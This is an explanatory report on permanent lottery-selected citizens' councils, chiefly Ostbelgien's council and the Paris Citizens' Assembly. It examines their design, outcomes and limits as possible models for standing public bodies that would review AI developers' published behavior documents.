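# Permanent citizens' councils in government as precedents for standing bodies on AI behavior

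## What is a standing citizens' council, and why compare it with AI governance?

A standing citizens' council is a public body whose members are residents chosen by lottery, and which outlasts any one group of members. Most only advise. They propose topics, study questions, write recommendations or check what a parliament did with earlier ones, while elected representatives make the final decisions. The best-known example is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of eastern Belgium, whose parliament voted on 25 February 2019 to create a permanent council of 24 residents. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* describes the council as the region's third democratic institution, beside the parliament and the executive. Paris, Brussels, Madrid, Toronto, the Austrian state of Vorarlberg and the US state of Oregon have created other versions, some of them quite different.

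### How the lottery works

Sortition is choosing the members of a public body by lottery. Courts use a form of it to fill juries. Jury service is compulsory, but service on a citizens' council almost never is, so the people who accept an invitation differ from those who don't. Organisers correct for this with a stratified lottery. In *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, a study for Luxembourg's parliament, El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025) compared eight European schemes and found that all of them select members in two stages. First, invitations go to people drawn at random from the population register. Then the organisers, or more often a polling firm working for them, pick the final members from those who accepted, so that the group matches the population on age, gender, education and place of residence.

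Suppose, for example, that a region of 60,000 adults wants a panel of 30, and 30% of its adults have a university degree. The organisers post 3,000 letters, one for every twenty adults, so about 900 reach graduates and 2,100 reach everyone else. Graduates tend to volunteer more often, so assume that 90 of them do and only 60 of the others. A plain draw from those 150 volunteers would give graduates 18 of the 30 seats on average, twice their share of the population. The organisers therefore reserve 9 seats for graduates and 21 for the rest, and draw within each group. A graduate who volunteered has a 10% chance of a seat, while a non-graduate volunteer has a 35% chance, but both groups get one seat for every 2,000 adults.

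Real draws apply several quotas at once, so the last step is to find combinations of 30 people that meet every quota, then choose one of those combinations at random.

Quotas on education even out the groups, but they don't correct for who volunteers within each group. In the example, only 60 of the 2,100 non-graduates who got a letter volunteered, and they probably have more free time or more interest in politics than the other 2,040. For this reason, evaluators of Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly recommended selecting people partly on their opinions about the topic. El Herfi and colleagues also cite research in which the public trusted panels less when their make-up was skewed. Payment and invitations in several languages help earlier, when people decide whether to reply. Brussels pays members of its committees €80 a day and sends invitations in seven languages, and Ostbelgien pays around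 €100 a meeting.

### From evidence to recommendations

Once chosen, members follow a similar routine nearly everywhere. They hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups, and agree on written recommendations. Trained facilitators share out the speaking time and stop confident members from taking over. A panel in Vorarlberg usually meets for a day and a half, while France's national citizens' conventions run for six to nine months.

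Whoever picks the experts has a good deal of influence over a group that starts out knowing little. In Ostbelgien, the citizens' council and its support staff choose the experts together. El Herfi and colleagues found the selection rules vague in several of the other schemes.

The recommendations are generally not binding. Many schemes instead have a response duty, which requires the authority to answer the recommendations, usually with reasons for each one it rejects.

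### Single assemblies and standing arrangements

Most citizens' assemblies happen once. A government picks a question, a contractor selects members by lottery, the members report, and the assembly dissolves. A standing body exists continuously or must meet repeatedly, under a rule that outlasts any single topic or group of members.

A standing council, in this sense, meets repeatedly and has a role defined by law. Veri and Stojanović (2026), in *Does Federalism Facilitate Permanent Minipublics?*, separate these two properties, which people often conflate. Ostbelgien's council has both. Lisbon's citizens' council met every year from 2022 to 2025, but no legal framework sets out its authority, so a mayor who lost interest could presumably stop convening it. Iceland's Constitutional Council of 2011 had a mandate from parliament but no provision for a second round.

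Among the seven cases there are three kinds of standing arrangement, and they differ in what survives between meetings.

A permanent citizens' council always has serving members, each of whom sits for a fixed term and is then replaced. Ostbelgien and Paris have councils of this kind, and Madrid had one. Ostbelgien's is an agenda council, which chooses topics and follows up on results. Temporary citizens' panels, each studying one question, make the recommendations.

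Under a permanent right to convene panels, the power to call a panel persists, but no citizens hold office between panels. In Brussels, legislators can set up a mixed committee, in which citizens chosen by lottery deliberate with elected legislators, and 1,000 residents can request one by signing a proposal. In Vorarlberg, the government, the parliament or 1,000 registered voters can call for a panel.

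The remaining arrangement is a panel that recurs for one kind of decision. Oregon gathers a new group to examine a measure the state is about to vote on. Toronto's panel, which advised the city's planners, comes close to being a permanent council because the same members served for about two years, but it belongs with Oregon's because its task was narrow.

The OECD's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (2021), a guide from an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a more finely divided list of eight models, including a duty to consult a panel before certain decisions.

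The German word *Bürgerrat* ("citizens' council") can be confusing because it refers to different bodies in different places. In Ostbelgien it means the permanent 24-member council, which has a legal right to pick topics, while a temporary panel is called a *Bürgerversammlung*. In Vorarlberg it means a temporary panel that meets for a day and a half over a weekend and then disbands. Germany's federal parliament also uses the word for temporary assemblies, which have 160 members.

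### The seven cases

| Place | Start | Size | Legal basis | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien | 2019 | Council of 24; panels of 25 to 50 | Decree of the regional parliament | Choose topics for panels and follow up their results | Active in November 2026 |
| Paris | 2021 | 100 | Decision of the city council | Propose policies and draft measures for the city council | Ongoing in January 2026 |
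| Brussels (mixed committees) | 2019 | 48 to 60, including legislators | Parliament's rules of procedure | Write recommendations on one topic | Rule in force in 2025 |
| Madrid | 2019 | 49 | City regulation | Review residents' proposals and advise the city | Ended after the 2019 change of city government |
| Vorarlberg | 2006; formalised in 2013 | 20 to 50 | State constitution and a government directive | Give a short, quick opinion on one question | In use; directive under review in 2025 |
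| Toronto | 2015 | 28 in the first group | Decision of the city's planning division | Advise on planning questions | First group served until 2017; a second followed |
| Oregon | 2010 | 20 to 24 | State statute | Explain a ballot measure to voters | In state law in January 2026 |

The evidence on status is much better for some rows than for others. Ostbelgien's council is clearly still active. Its eighth panel, of about 30 residents, began work on spatial planning in September 2026, according to *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*, by the regional broadcaster BRF. Two months later the council was inviting all residents to propose and vote on topics for 2027, according to BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*.

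Paris is a less certain case. It took Ostbelgien as its inspiration, according to Noema's *A Movement That's Quietly Reshaping Democracy For The Better*. Veri and Stojanović counted it among ongoing attempts at permanence in January 2026, but that was before the city elections in March. They also listed Madrid, where the lottery-selected council had lost its place years earlier.

Brussels also has a climate assembly, which is separate from its committees. The regional government launched it in 2022, and an ordinance of March 2024 made it formally permanent. El Herfi and colleagues considered its future doubtful after the 2024 regional elections.

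These places also differ greatly in size. Ostbelgien has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants (shortcut, *The Ostbelgien Model*, 2022), though it passes its own laws, as a German state does.

### Why governments moved towards permanence

In 2020, Claudia Chwalisz and her colleagues at the OECD collected 289 examples of deliberation by people chosen by lottery. Nearly all happened only once, on a topic that public officials had chosen. Only 14 were institutionalised.

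Together, those features let the government decide whether, when and about what the public deliberates. It can call an assembly only when it expects an answer that suits it. The political scientist Dimitri Courant, whom Veri and Stojanović quote, warns of "arbitrary and opportunistic use". A standing rule removes some of that discretion, especially where the citizens pick the topics themselves.

The other practical argument for a standing council is follow-up. A recommendation may need a year or more to become a law or a budget line, and by then a one-off assembly has usually disbanded. Luxembourg ran two one-off assemblies, in 2021 and 2022, and the evaluators of both asked for transparent follow-up and more continuous formats. In Ostbelgien, the council questions ministers and parliamentary committees about earlier recommendations, and El Herfi and colleagues think this makes the recommendations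 harder to dismiss. They also rate Ostbelgien the most successful of the eight schemes they examined in concretely affecting policy. That fits the argument, but a tiny region with a willing parliament might have done well with a weaker design.

A permanent citizens' council can be inexpensive. The Ostbelgien system costs about €90,000 a year, plus €50,000 to €150,000 depending on how many panels meet. France's one-off climate convention cost around €6 million, but it brought together 150 people from across a large country over many months. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that scale and length affect cost more than permanence does.

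Fiket, Allegretti and Pudar Drasko (2026), in *Towards an Innovative Democracy*, draw on research by Hadrien Macq and Vincent Jacquet to argue that political elites often back these bodies more to restore trust in existing institutions than to share power. A council created for that reason could still be useful, but its founding speeches are weak evidence, and it matters more who sets its agenda, who must respond to it, and who can abolish it. Fiket and colleagues add that fixed procedures protect participation from sudden reversal but can also harden into routine.

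Few governments above the city level have set up a permanent citizens' council. European parliaments and governments launched 117 deliberative processes at national or regional level between 2000 and 2022, according to the yearly counts that El Herfi and colleagues reproduce. Their comparison of schemes with some degree of permanence covers eight, including the German federal assemblies and the European Commission's citizens' panels, neither of which has a standing legal basis.

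Veri and Stojanović found a similar pattern in a wider sample. They used statistical clustering to sort 39 cases from all levels of government into four groups. Nine cases fell into a group whose members are typically regional, recurring and firmly established in law. Six of those nine were in federal states, where regions can legislate without waiting for the national government. Another ten cases fell into a group of national assemblies, typically called once. Veri and Stojanović treat the pattern as exploratory because the numbers are so small, which seems right.

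The one exception at the national level is France, which has had a permanent council with members selected at random since 1969. Its members come from the armed forces, and it represents soldiers rather than the whole country.

### Why compare these councils with AI governance

A behavior document is a developer's published statement of how its AI models should act. It covers topics such as whose instructions a model should follow, what it should refuse, how it should handle politically contested subjects, and which consideration should take priority when two conflict. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Each company writes its own document and uses it to guide training. Neither document is a law, and the companies can change them when they like.

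A standing citizens' council is a useful comparison because AI developers often revise the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and issued several revised versions in 2025. Anthropic published a constitution in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Most past exercises consulted the public only once, so the developer received advice on only the current text. A year later, the passage the participants discussed may be gone, and new passages may cover abilities that models did not have when they met. The participants have no official role in judging whether the new version follows their recommendations. Governments had the same problem with one-off assemblies, and some responded by setting up permanent bodies. The Ostbelgien council asks ministers what they have done a year after a panel reports, and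 a standing body on AI behavior could do something similar each time a developer publishes a revision.

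## How does the Ostbelgien citizens' council work?

Ostbelgien is the smallest self-governing part of the Belgian federation, with nine municipalities and two towns. It passed from Germany to Belgium under the Treaty of Versailles and gained its autonomy as Belgium became a federal state. Its 25-member parliament legislates on health, education and other matters, so a citizens' panel there can address people who have the power to act. Most members also hold another job, and they meet their voters all the time.

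*Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2022) gives the fullest account of how the council came about. Niessen and Reuchamps both belonged to the expert group that designed the council, so their account is not detached.

### From a trial to a decree

In September and October 2017 the parliament tried out a single panel of 20 residents, chosen by lottery, on childcare. Participants and politicians liked it, but recruitment was difficult and the group was not very diverse. Some of its recommendations concerned matters outside the region's powers, and others fitted badly with the government's existing plans.

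Late that year Oliver Paasch, who heads the regional government, met David Van Reybrouck, whose book *Against Elections* argues for giving lotteries a regular place in politics. Van Reybrouck had helped found the G1000, a Belgian group named after its 2011 citizens' summit. The parliament asked the G1000 to design a permanent form of citizen involvement. Fourteen experts met in Eupen, the regional capital, for three days in July 2018 and questioned the leaders of all six parties. They set out their design in G1000's *Proposal for a model of permanent citizen involvement in the policy-making* (2018).

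Two parties had doubts about the plan. The Christian Democrats (CSP), the largest party but in opposition, thought a permanent structure went too far and preferred panels called as needed. Vivant, an anti-establishment party, thought the plan was too weak because it did not guarantee that politicians would act. The other four parties introduced the decree, as Belgian regions call their laws. On 25 February 2019, to the sponsors' surprise, the CSP and Vivant announced their support at a press conference, and the parliament passed the decree unanimously.

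The vote took place three months before an election, and Niessen and Reuchamps think that opposing a jointly developed plan for more citizen participation would have been politically risky. The unanimous result is therefore weaker evidence that the politicians believed in the plan than it looks. Niessen and Reuchamps also point out that residents had not asked for the council, which politicians and experts conceived, designed and set up.

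### Why the council does not answer its own questions

The experts proposed that the council pick topics and the panels write the recommendations, rather than having one standing assembly do both. They described this as a separation of power within the citizens' process.

A council member who runs a nursery might want higher subsidies. In a single assembly, she could argue for childcare as the topic, help word the question and help write the answer. Under the Ostbelgien rules, she can still get childcare onto the agenda, but about 30 other people will write the recommendations, and they may decide that the money should go elsewhere. Lobbying her is also less worthwhile because she doesn't write the recommendations.

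The G1000 also wanted citizens to control the work before and after each panel, through a permanent council. It proposed filling the council with former panel members because they would know from experience how a panel runs and wouldn't rely on others to explain it. It wanted short terms so that members would not come to resemble career politicians, and the decree set them at 18 months.

The separation is only partial, because the council also words the question, appoints the facilitators and selects the experts, and each of those choices can push a panel towards an answer. One safeguard is an advisory group for each panel that checks whether the information is balanced. The G1000 imagined each group as six to eight knowledgeable people with differing views. Council members once sat on panels, so some end up asking ministers about recommendations they helped to write. This probably makes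 them persistent, but it doesn't make them neutral judges of whether the government has done enough.

A permanent secretary runs the lottery, prepares documents, finds speakers and manages the budget. The G1000 suggested placing the secretary under the region's ombudsperson to keep the post independent. The parliament instead made the post part of its own staff, but gave the council the right to supervise and instruct the secretary. Anna Stuers, the first secretary, took the post in 2019 and still held it in March 2026.

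### The first council

Council members come from past panels, and only the council can convene a panel, so the decree included a one-off rule for filling the first 24 seats.

Each of the six parties in parliament named one member of the council. Six more were chosen by lottery from the 2017 childcare panel, where ten of the 20 participants had offered to serve. For the last twelve seats, the secretary wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over. A lottery stratified by age, gender, education and place of residence then picked twelve members and twelve substitutes from the 115 who accepted. That acceptance rate of nearly 12% is low, but Niessen and Reuchamps put the usual rate at about 5%.

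The founders then had to leave in a fixed order. After the first panel, the six party nominees and two people from the childcare trial would give up their seats to former members of that panel. The other four trial participants and four of the lottery members would follow after the second panel, and the last eight founders after the third. The parties thus held a quarter of the seats when the council chose its first topic, and the decree gave them none after the first rotation.

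### One topic from start to finish

The council first met on 16 September 2019 and invited residents to suggest topics, online or on paper, until the end of October. It published the suggestions and let each resident support up to three. In late November, the council itself decided that the first panel would consider how to improve conditions for staff and patients in health care.

That panel met in February 2020, but the pandemic interrupted it within weeks. Panels in Ostbelgien try to reach consensus. If they fail, a recommendation needs four-fifths of the votes, with at least four-fifths of the members present, and those who disagree can attach a statement. The care panel eventually agreed on 14 recommendations.

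The parliamentary committee responsible for the subject then hears the panel in public, answers each recommendation together with the minister, and reports back to the panel after a year. In Mehr Demokratie's 2021 interview *Creatively searching for solutions*, Stuers expected the review of the care recommendations in January 2022, more than two years after the council had picked the topic.

Half of the 14 recommendations had some effect, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. The region created scholarships for students entering understaffed occupations such as nursing, who must repay the money if they later practise elsewhere. All residential care centres now have councils of residents' relatives, and all care facilities have ombudspersons. The government also set staffing standards and raised pay in the sector by about 12% on average.

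Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for citizens' assemblies, lists all of these as results of the panel. That is easy to believe for the relatives' councils, which are a small and specific change with no obvious sponsor elsewhere. The panel's role in the pay rise is more doubtful, because the pandemic put governments across Europe under pressure to pay care workers better, and this one might well have done so without a panel.

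About 1,500 residents get a letter each year, and about 30 of those interested become panel members, according to Gross's New York Times report, *Democracy Is in Trouble. This Region Is Turning to Its People*. They meet on Saturdays from nine to four, roughly every two weeks from September, for about five meetings, according to a press release from the regional parliament, the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft. Gross watched members of the seventh panel, including a truck driver, a physical therapist and a laboratory assistant, argue about retirement policy in the parliament building. Later panels have moved faster than earlier ones. The seventh agreed its recommendations in November 2025 and presented them in committee on 17 December, and the committees gave their answers on 4 March 2026, according to the parliament's *Ausschuss IV*.

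Keeping up attendance is a persistent difficulty. No meeting of the second panel had full attendance, although few members left altogether, according to the observers' report, *Beobachtungsbericht zur zweiten Bürgerversammlung des Permanenten Bürgerdialogs*. The observers thought that raising the membership to 30 had helped. They noticed that the younger members stayed partly because another member took a personal interest in them, and suggested a mentoring scheme.

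### The panels so far

| Panel | Topic | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditions for staff and patients in care | First met in February 2020 |
| 2 | Inclusive education | Finished before autumn 2021 |
| 3 | Affordable and sustainable housing | Recommendations in February 2022 |
| 4 | Digital participation | 2022 or 2023 |
| 5 | Integration of immigrants | Finished by autumn 2024 |
| 6 | Teaching emotional skills in schools | Recommendations in November 2024 |
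| 7 | Making later life attractive and enriching | Recommendations in November 2025 |
| 8 | Spatial planning | Began in September 2026, according to BRF |

These are practical subjects, close to the region's everyday responsibilities, and the panels have tended to respond with long lists of ideas. The housing panel produced 45, ranging from shared flats to rural building, according to *45 ideas on the future of housing* (2022). Some results are new institutions. After the panel on inclusive education, the parliament passed a law in 2022 that set up an advisory board for people with disabilities, and the government appointed its members the following April. Other results are less concrete. The government's digital strategy of March 2024 mentions the citizens' dialogue several times and includes several of the fourth panel's recommendations, but it is still some way from making a change that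 residents would notice.

### The school smartphone ban

The result foreigners cite most readily is a ban on smartphones in schools. According to Carnegie UK, a panel proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later panel argued for a total one, and the total ban took effect in 2025. Carnegie UK does not identify the panels, but the subjects and dates suggest they were the fourth, on digital participation, and the sixth, on emotional skills in schools.

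The ban covers smartphones, smartwatches and other connected devices in all primary and secondary schools, during lessons and breaks. Pupils may still carry a phone. Heinen and Schell, reporting for the broadcaster BRF, stress that the rule forbids private use, that each school settles the details, and that an evaluation is due within a year of the rule's introduction.

The party Vivant also asked for a phone ban, and it raised the subject before the panels did. In March 2016, before the childcare trial, it sent the government a written question about phones in schools. The government answered that each school made its own rules, which ranged from none to a complete ban (Vivant, 2018). In November 2023 the party called for a comprehensive ban in all schools. Vivant (2023) cites France, the Netherlands and UNESCO in support, but does not cite a citizens' panel. BRF reported that Vivant also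 proposed in the education committee that the parliamentary groups write a ban into law together. The socialist SP opposed a general ban and wanted to let schools decide.

Some schools had banned phone use before the regional rule. The Pater Damian secondary school in Eupen did so about three years earlier, and its head told Heinen and Schell that pupils talked to each other more and disrupted fewer lessons.

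French-speaking primary schools in Belgium banned smartphones from autumn 2024. Late that year, the German-speaking school networks and the government agreed on a common rule. The education minister, Jérôme Franssen, announced it, citing fewer distractions, a better learning environment and more contact between pupils, according to The Brussels Times' *Smartphones banned from German-speaking schools from next school year* (2024). Neither that article nor Heinen and Schell's report mentions a citizens' panel. A year later, all three of Belgium's language communities had bans, and The Brussels Times' *Belgium to enforce nationwide school ban on mobile phones this term* says the German-speaking ban closely followed the French-speaking one.

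The timing casts doubt on the stronger version of the story. The sixth panel's recommendations reached parliament on 19 November 2024. If that panel was the one that asked for a total ban, it did so only weeks before the announcement, when the government was probably already talking to the school networks.

So Ostbelgien would probably have had a ban by about 2025 without any panels. The 2022 proposal is better evidence of influence, since it came before Vivant called for a comprehensive ban and before the French-speaking schools acted. The proposal may have made a restriction easier for politicians to defend, which is a weaker effect than causing one.

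Pupils had little part in it. The region's youth council, RDJ, complained that it would have been easy to discuss the phone ban with them and work on solutions together. Panel members must be at least 16, so most of the pupils now covered by the ban were too young to serve.

### How practice outgrew the decree

Under the original decree, the council follows up on recommendations mainly by reading progress reports from the secretary, but its members do much more. *The Ostbelgien Model: five years on* (Velghe, Bottin, Niessen and colleagues, 2025) describes regular informal meetings that the council initiates with the responsible minister and the chair of the parliamentary committee. Council representatives now also sit in on committee meetings, where they can explain what a panel meant by a recommendation and hear directly what is happening to it. These arrangements grew out of habit and goodwill,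 so a less friendly minister could presumably drop the informal meetings without breaking the decree.

The panels' early recommendations often asked for something that already existed or were too vague to turn into law. The organisers now encourage members to explain their reasons at more length, so that legislators can still act on the intention when the wording doesn't work.

The parliament amended the decree around its fifth anniversary, with every party group in favour, as Pesch reported for BRF. One amendment gave the Bureau, the parliament's all-party steering committee, a role in proposing topics. Another reduced the number of panels to five per five-year parliamentary term. The council could previously convene one to three a year, or up to 15 per term. Velghe and colleagues attribute the reduction to workload, because the staff and the council had to follow up several panels at once.

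The cut changed little in practice, because the parliament removed an option that the council had not managed to use. Only five panels had finished by autumn 2024, five years after the council first met. A region with more staff might have used the option, though, and the council can no longer add a second panel every year when several urgent topics come up together.

The council continued after the June 2024 election, which brought in a new government. Franssen, who had led the CSP group in parliament when it was resisting a permanent structure, became education minister. In its opening declaration that September, published by ProDG (2024), the government praised the citizens' dialogue as one of the region's ways of keeping politics in touch with people's lives. The parliament finished work on the sixth panel's recommendations on 30 March 2026, 16 months after receiving them, according to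 Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft's *Ausschuss III*. The seventh panel's members are due back by March 2027 to hear what has happened to their recommendations.

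## How does the Paris Citizens' Assembly get its proposals adopted?

Paris has about 2.2 million inhabitants, nearly 30 times as many as Ostbelgien. Once a year, its Citizens' Assembly can put a text of its own to a vote in the city council, a power the Ostbelgien council lacks. In July 2024 the city council adopted one on homelessness, after assembly members went through it line by line with officials and politicians.

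### From a panel of 30 to an assembly of 100

In 2019, when President Macron called a national debate, Paris asked 30 residents chosen by lottery how to involve inhabitants better in the city. They proposed a permanent assembly, and the city council accepted the idea that September. In spring 2021 Anouch Toranian, the deputy mayor for citizen participation, commissioned a design from the Federation for Innovation in Democracy Europe (FIDE), a non-profit. The city then negotiated a text with the other parties, and a majority of the council approved it on 14 October 2021.

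FIDE's *The “Assemblée Citoyenne de Paris” as an institutionalized model of deliberative democracy* presents the assembly as an extended version of the Ostbelgien model. Paris copied the pairing of a permanent body with temporary panels, which were planned as "citizens' juries" of 17 people working for up to three months. But the Paris assembly has 100 members, compared with 24 in Ostbelgien's permanent body, and they come directly from the population rather than from earlier panels. The assembly also writes the final text. Under FIDE's design, the jury would only submit a report, which the assembly would turn into a bill.

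Even on paper, this weakened the Ostbelgien separation between the people who choose a question and the people who answer it. In practice, little of it remains. By 2022 the city described calling the jury as optional for the assembly, and both of the assembly's bills so far have come from working groups of its own members. A member who argued for homelessness as a topic could go on to write the measures. This probably made members more committed to the result, but it removed the protection that the Ostbelgien rules offer.

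Members serve for about a year. Since the second assembly, 80 have come from the electoral rolls, 15 from residents with non-EU citizenship, and five from the city's 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*.

### What the assembly can do

FIDE's note and the city's own description from 2022, Ville de Paris' *Fiche de candidature*, set out six formal powers.

| Power | What it allows |
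|---|---|
| Topical question | Question the city executive during a council meeting |
| Citizens' motion (*vœu*, literally "wish") | Ask the council to endorse a request, with no legal effect |
| Citizens' bill (*délibération*) | Put a text to a council vote once a year; if it passes, it is a formal decision of the city |
| Evaluation | Call for a review of one city policy a year |
| Citizens' jury | Have a separate lottery-selected group study one question |
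| Participatory budget | Choose the yearly theme for a fund of about €100 million |

The city must also answer the assembly's work in writing, once when it receives the work and again a year later.

A citizens' motion has no legal force, but it differs less from a bill than that suggests, because the council votes on both and the same majority decides how seriously the city takes them. Alongside the homelessness bill, the council adopted a citizens' motion asking for 100 "garden streets" with at least half of their surface left permeable. In March 2025, the council included garden streets in its biodiversity plan.

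Under article 15 of the council's rules of procedure, the assembly also has to submit its bill through the deputy mayor for citizen participation. The assembly's 2025 bill is therefore headed "bill of the executive presented in the name of the Citizens' Assembly". Its introduction opens in the members' voice and closes with the mayor's signature line. Article 15 doesn't cover the case where a deputy mayor dislikes the text and delays submitting it, though this was unlikely to happen under an administration that wanted the assembly to succeed.

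### The first assembly's three motions

The first assembly worked from November 2021 to March 2023, in groups on education and social questions, the environment, and public space. Its members spent roughly the first six months learning about their subjects and narrowing them. They then gave each group's priorities to the executive, which used them to define a more precise assignment.

The first assembly produced three motions. A presentation from the Japanese research institute IGES links to them by subject: a plan for teaching children to read, the renovation of buildings, and a "street code" for public space. Mehr Demokratie reports that the council adopted everything the first assembly submitted, but counts four motions and a bill. That doesn't fit the city's total of five motions and two bills from the first three assemblies. The second and third produced one motion and one bill each,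 which leaves three motions and no bills for the first.

The assembly did not use its most important power in its first cycle. The members had to learn how the city works before they could propose changes, and the organisers were learning too. For the second assembly, the organisers strengthened the last stage of the process, in which citizens' ideas become a formal text.

### The homelessness bill, step by step

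The fullest account comes from Elian Belon, the assembly's secretary general, in an interview for DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law*. Another is by Chwalisz (2025), who founded DemocracyNext, helped design the assembly and sat on the committee that oversees its rules. Both know the process firsthand but have reasons to present it favorably.

The second assembly split into two groups. One would write a bill on one of three subjects the mayor and her executive had offered (policing, homelessness or advertising in public spaces), and the other would write a motion on a subject of its own choice. The members picked homelessness for the bill and greener streets for the motion. Forty joined the homelessness group, knowing it would take more of their time.

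The group began by defining the problem, then spent three or four months studying it. Over the whole process, its members heard more than 30 witnesses, made seven site visits and attended 16 half-day workshops. They were paid €50 per half-day. They learned early that the national government, not the city, is responsible for emergency housing. They kept emergency housing in their proposals anyway, and the city agreed to lobby the government on the parts it could not carry out itself.

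After the hearings, the group agreed on 43 recommendations. Citizens, politicians and civil servants then worked through them one at a time in three drafting sessions. They discussed what was possible and by when, what the city was already doing, which ideas would work better combined, and which had to change to fit existing services. Some of these discussions were tense and ran over time. The sessions produced 20 measures, with wording settled "down to the comma", as Belon puts it.

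The working group approved the text and took it to the full assembly, which had the power to amend it. The assembly discussed the text and passed it unanimously. The organisers had invited the opposition parties to every plenary session and talked to all the party groups before the vote. Two members of the assembly presented the bill to the council and its committees. The council adopted it by a show of hands on 9 July 2024, according to Conseil de Paris' *Compte rendu sommaire* (2024), the official summary of the session. The summary lists no amendments to the bill. It records many other votes that week as unanimous, but not this one, so the talks with the parties apparently did not win over every councillor.

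### What happened to the other recommendations

Belon says that the drafters merged some recommendations and discarded others, but neither he nor Chwalisz lists the original 43, so their accounts don't show how much of what the citizens asked for was kept. The 20 measures could contain nearly all of it if the drafters mostly combined recommendations in twos and threes, but if they merged only a few, about half of the recommendations were dropped.

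Formally, the citizens decided, because nothing could go to the council without the approval of the working group and then of the full assembly. But they made their decisions in discussions with officials who knew far more about budgets, staffing and law, and they needed the executive to bring the bill to the council. They could have insisted on a measure that the city called unworkable, but they would have risked having no bill, or one that the majority would vote down.

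The final wording of the measures gives some indication of the outcome. Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025), the city's progress booklet, reproduces all 20. Some are specific and new: a committee in every district to follow the situation of each person living on the street, a reception centre for newly arrived migrants, and a study tracking young people from age 17 to 25 as they leave the care system. Others are cautious: the city is to "plan" at least 3,000 more shelter places and to study whether a new financial benefit would be worthwhile. Nine of the 20 continue, improve or expand something the city was already doing, such as building public housing or giving legal help.

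### Did a citizens' assembly write a law?

The city itself encourages this description. Ville de Paris' recruitment leaflet *L'Assemblée citoyenne de Paris en 8 questions* (2024) tells residents that a *délibération* is "a law for the City of Paris". DemocracyNext's headline also describes the assembly as passing a bill into law.

The Paris council adopted the homelessness bill as a *délibération*, the ordinary form in which a French city council takes decisions. The same morning, it used one to grant €19,009 to an association that helps isolated older people. A *délibération* commits the city's administration within the city's own powers. It can't bind the national government, so the part of the bill on emergency housing depends on lobbying. The money still has to come through the city's budgets, and a later council can change course. None of the 20 measures imposes a duty on residents or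 landlords. The bill is closer to a policy programme that citizens helped to write than to a law written by citizens.

The 2024 bill was the first from the permanent assembly. Chwalisz also calls it the first case of a major political body directly adopting legislation from a citizens' assembly, but the city says the proposals of the 30 residents in 2019 had already led to a citizens' *délibération* with the same legal force as any other.

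Joint drafting could have strengthened the citizens' ideas or filtered them. Chwalisz argues that it strengthened them. Normally, an assembly submits its report and disbands, and officials then spend months deciding what it meant and which parts to accept. Ideas get diluted when nobody who proposed them is present. In Paris, the citizens were there to explain their ideas and object. Three sessions with officials are also a good remedy for the vague or redundant recommendations that troubled Ostbelgien's early panels. The assembly's unanimous vote suggests that the members still recognised the bill as their own.

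The less flattering reading is that proposals have an easier time when they fit the city's existing plans. The assembly has part-time members and one full-time member of staff, while the city has about 55,000 permanent employees. When an official says a measure is impossible, the members can rarely check whether it is impossible or merely unwelcome. One of the 20 measures, for instance, asks that vulnerable people get a first assessment at whichever social service they approach. The city had started a similar reform in April 2024, three months before the council vote, by letting homeless people use any of its three specialised reception centres. Either side may have picked up the idea from the other.

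Unanimity doesn't settle this, because people who have spent a year on a text may well prefer 20 achievable measures to a fight over the rest. A comparison of the 43 recommendations with the final bill, giving a reason for each deletion, would come much closer to settling it.

Joint drafting can also make rejections less visible to the public, a drawback Chwalisz's essay doesn't weigh. Under an ordinary response duty, a government rejects recommendations in public, but in Paris the rejections came before the text was final. An outsider would see that the council adopted all 20 measures, but not that the citizens had started with 43 recommendations. The assembly's members probably knew more about why an idea failed than panel members elsewhere, but everyone else knew less. Publishing the original list alongside the bill would be easy and would fix most of this problem.

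### The third assembly and "new powers"

The third assembly began in September 2024 and chose democracy in Paris as its topic from four options. Forty-eight members took part in the workshops. They held 44 hearings, 16 with city staff and only four with elected politicians. Their bill, Assemblée citoyenne de Paris' *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (2025) ("New powers for Parisians to decide"), contains 20 measures. The council adopted it in July 2025, according to Ville de Paris' *Création d’Assemblées citoyennes d’arrondissement* (2025).

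The bill does less than its title suggests. Paris holds occasional citywide votes on questions that the executive chooses, and the members wanted residents to be able to propose questions. The bill allows this, but the executive still decides which questions go to a vote and only has to explain its choice publicly. Other measures would open these votes to non-EU residents, extend selection by lottery and payment of members to the city's youth council and its council of European residents, and create a yearly "participation week". The members write that they deliberately chose to improve existing schemes rather than invent new ones. That was sensible for people with a year to work, and it also suited the administration. They put their more ambitious ideas about national institutions into a separate appeal of 16 measures to the French state, which the council did not have to vote on.

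The most substantial measure invites the city's districts, the *arrondissements*, to set up permanent assemblies. The citizens acknowledged that they could not legally force the district town halls to do so. A working group of assembly members, district politicians and officials met twice that year and drafted a common framework. Each district assembly would have at least 22 members, at least 70% of them chosen by lottery, serving for 10 to 18 months. Each district council would decide whether to create one. Mehr Demokratie reports that the 11th arrondissement had already adopted a charter in May 2025, and that local politicians there disagreed about paying the members.

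### After the March 2026 election

After the city elections of March 2026, the new council elected Emmanuel Grégoire as mayor on 29 March with 103 votes, according to Ville de Paris' *Emmanuel Grégoire officially elected mayor of Paris* (2026). Grégoire is a Socialist, like his predecessor Anne Hidalgo, and was her first deputy until 2024. The election did not bring hostile newcomers to power, so it was a mild test of Chwalisz's claim that formal rules help an assembly outlast changes of government.

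Even so, it is unclear whether the assembly is still operating. The city's summer 2026 magazine (Ville de Paris, 2026) introduces "hyperproximity" as the new team's method for staying close to Parisians, which could mean building on the assembly or replacing it. The third assembly's members finished their work in 2025. If the city has not drawn a fourth group since, the permanent assembly has had no members for about a year.

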